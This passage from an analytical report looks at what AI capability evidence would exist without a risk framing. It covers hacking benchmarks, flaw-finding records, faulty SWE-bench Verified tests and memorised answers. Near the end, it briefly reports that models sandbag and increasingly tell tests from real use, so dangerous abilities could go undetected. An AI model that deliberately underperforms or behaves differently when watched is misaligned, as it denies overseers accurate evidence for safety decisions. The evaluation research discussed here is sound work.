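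An outside group could not have run its own benchmark on the stronger version without Anthropic's permission, so academics might have had a suitable test but no result.

Finding software flaws is a different skill from exploiting them, and Epoch found no public benchmark of flaw-finding that could still distinguish the best models. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview, so much of the rise may reflect spending rather than ability. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Real-world records are no easier to interpret than benchmark scores, and they are available only after people have used the model.

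Hacking has since become part of ordinary benchmarking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the organisation began tracking nine more benchmarks in June, including some on cybersecurity. This suggests that general observers would eventually have covered hacking even if nobody had framed it as a risk, although Epoch could add these benchmarks only because somebody had built them.

### Faulty tests and memorised answers

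A benchmark may also measure its own subject badly. Software developers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified two years before OpenAI audited it in 2026. Of the 500 problems, OpenAI examined the 138 that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

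The faulty tests affect at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, yet Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Some of the faulty tests probably accept a solution that happens to resemble the original programmer's, and a model could also have remembered the published answer. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether a model passed these tests by luck or from memory. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic took steps to reduce the effect of test material in the model's training data.

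Faulty tests do more harm to a safety decision than to a ranking. Suppose that no model can pass the 82 faulty problems, that one model can solve 90% of the other 418, and that another can solve 80%. They score 75% and 67% overall, so the better model still ranks first. But if the developer has promised safeguards at a score of 80%, the better model stays below the threshold even though it can solve 90% of the sound problems. The ranking also becomes unreliable once the best models have solved nearly all the sound problems, because the remaining differences between them are mostly chance.

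Memorised answers have roughly the opposite effect. Suppose a model can solve 300 of the 500 problems and has memorised the answers to 100 others. It scores 80% and wrongly ranks above a rival that solves 70% without memorised answers. In a safety decision, the same error produces a false alarm, which is usually less harmful than a missed danger.

Memorisation can still lead a developer to miss a danger when its safety baseline is an older model. If remembered answers raised the older model's score, a more capable new model may score slightly lower and look no more dangerous. A developer may also dismiss a high score because it suspects memorisation. OpenAI avoided this with GPT-6 Astra by testing it on recently published flaws.

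Hacking benchmarks have similar faults. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of attack the benchmark requires, so Epoch treats 65% as the highest possible score. A model that scores 50% has therefore achieved about 77% of what is possible. A regulator who set a threshold at 60% of the tasks, unaware of this ceiling, would not act until a model had achieved about 92% of what is possible.

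### What evidence would have existed

A general score would probably have shown that models were acquiring more hazardous knowledge, but not how much help they give. In the laboratory trial of novices, models with high biology scores made little clear difference to the main result.

It is harder to say whether ordinary benchmarks would have produced the evidence about misbehaviour. People who run them would catch some cheating, but sandbagging matters little to them. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Academics might have noticed this in general research on models, but they would have had no reason to build experiments around it.

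Companies would have published benchmark scores when they released their models, because high scores attract customers. But independent results before release require the company's cooperation and sometimes a government's. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, and that AISI had resumed testing by October 2026. If a government institute set up to test for risk can lose access, a university group with a new benchmark would probably have had less.

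The table gives a judgement for each kind of evidence. "Likely available" means available at about the same time as in reality, and "likely later" means available only after companies had made the decisions it could have informed. "Unlikely" means that nobody would have gathered the evidence, or that outsiders would not have seen it.

| Kind of evidence | Without a risk framing | Reason | Confidence |
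|---|---|---|---|
| General autonomy | likely available | academics built several agent benchmarks in 2023 without citing catastrophe; tests with very long tasks might have come later | moderate |
| Coding | likely available | customers pay for it and companies compete on it, though the checked version of SWE-bench might have come later | high |
| AI research | likely later | companies need to measure it for their own work but have little reason to publish; academic tests existed by 2023, but the comparison with human experts came from METR | low to moderate |
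| Hacking | likely later | programming scores give a rough warning and security firms have a commercial interest, but risk funders and government institutes paid for many of the harder tests | moderate |
| Biological uplift | unlikely | general scores track hazardous knowledge, but nobody has a commercial reason to run trials with novices | moderate to high |
| Misbehaviour under test | unlikely | benchmark builders would catch some cheating but have little reason to look for deliberate underperformance | moderate |
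| Independent results before release | unlikely | outsiders need early access, often with safeguards removed, and companies have little commercial reason to grant it | high |
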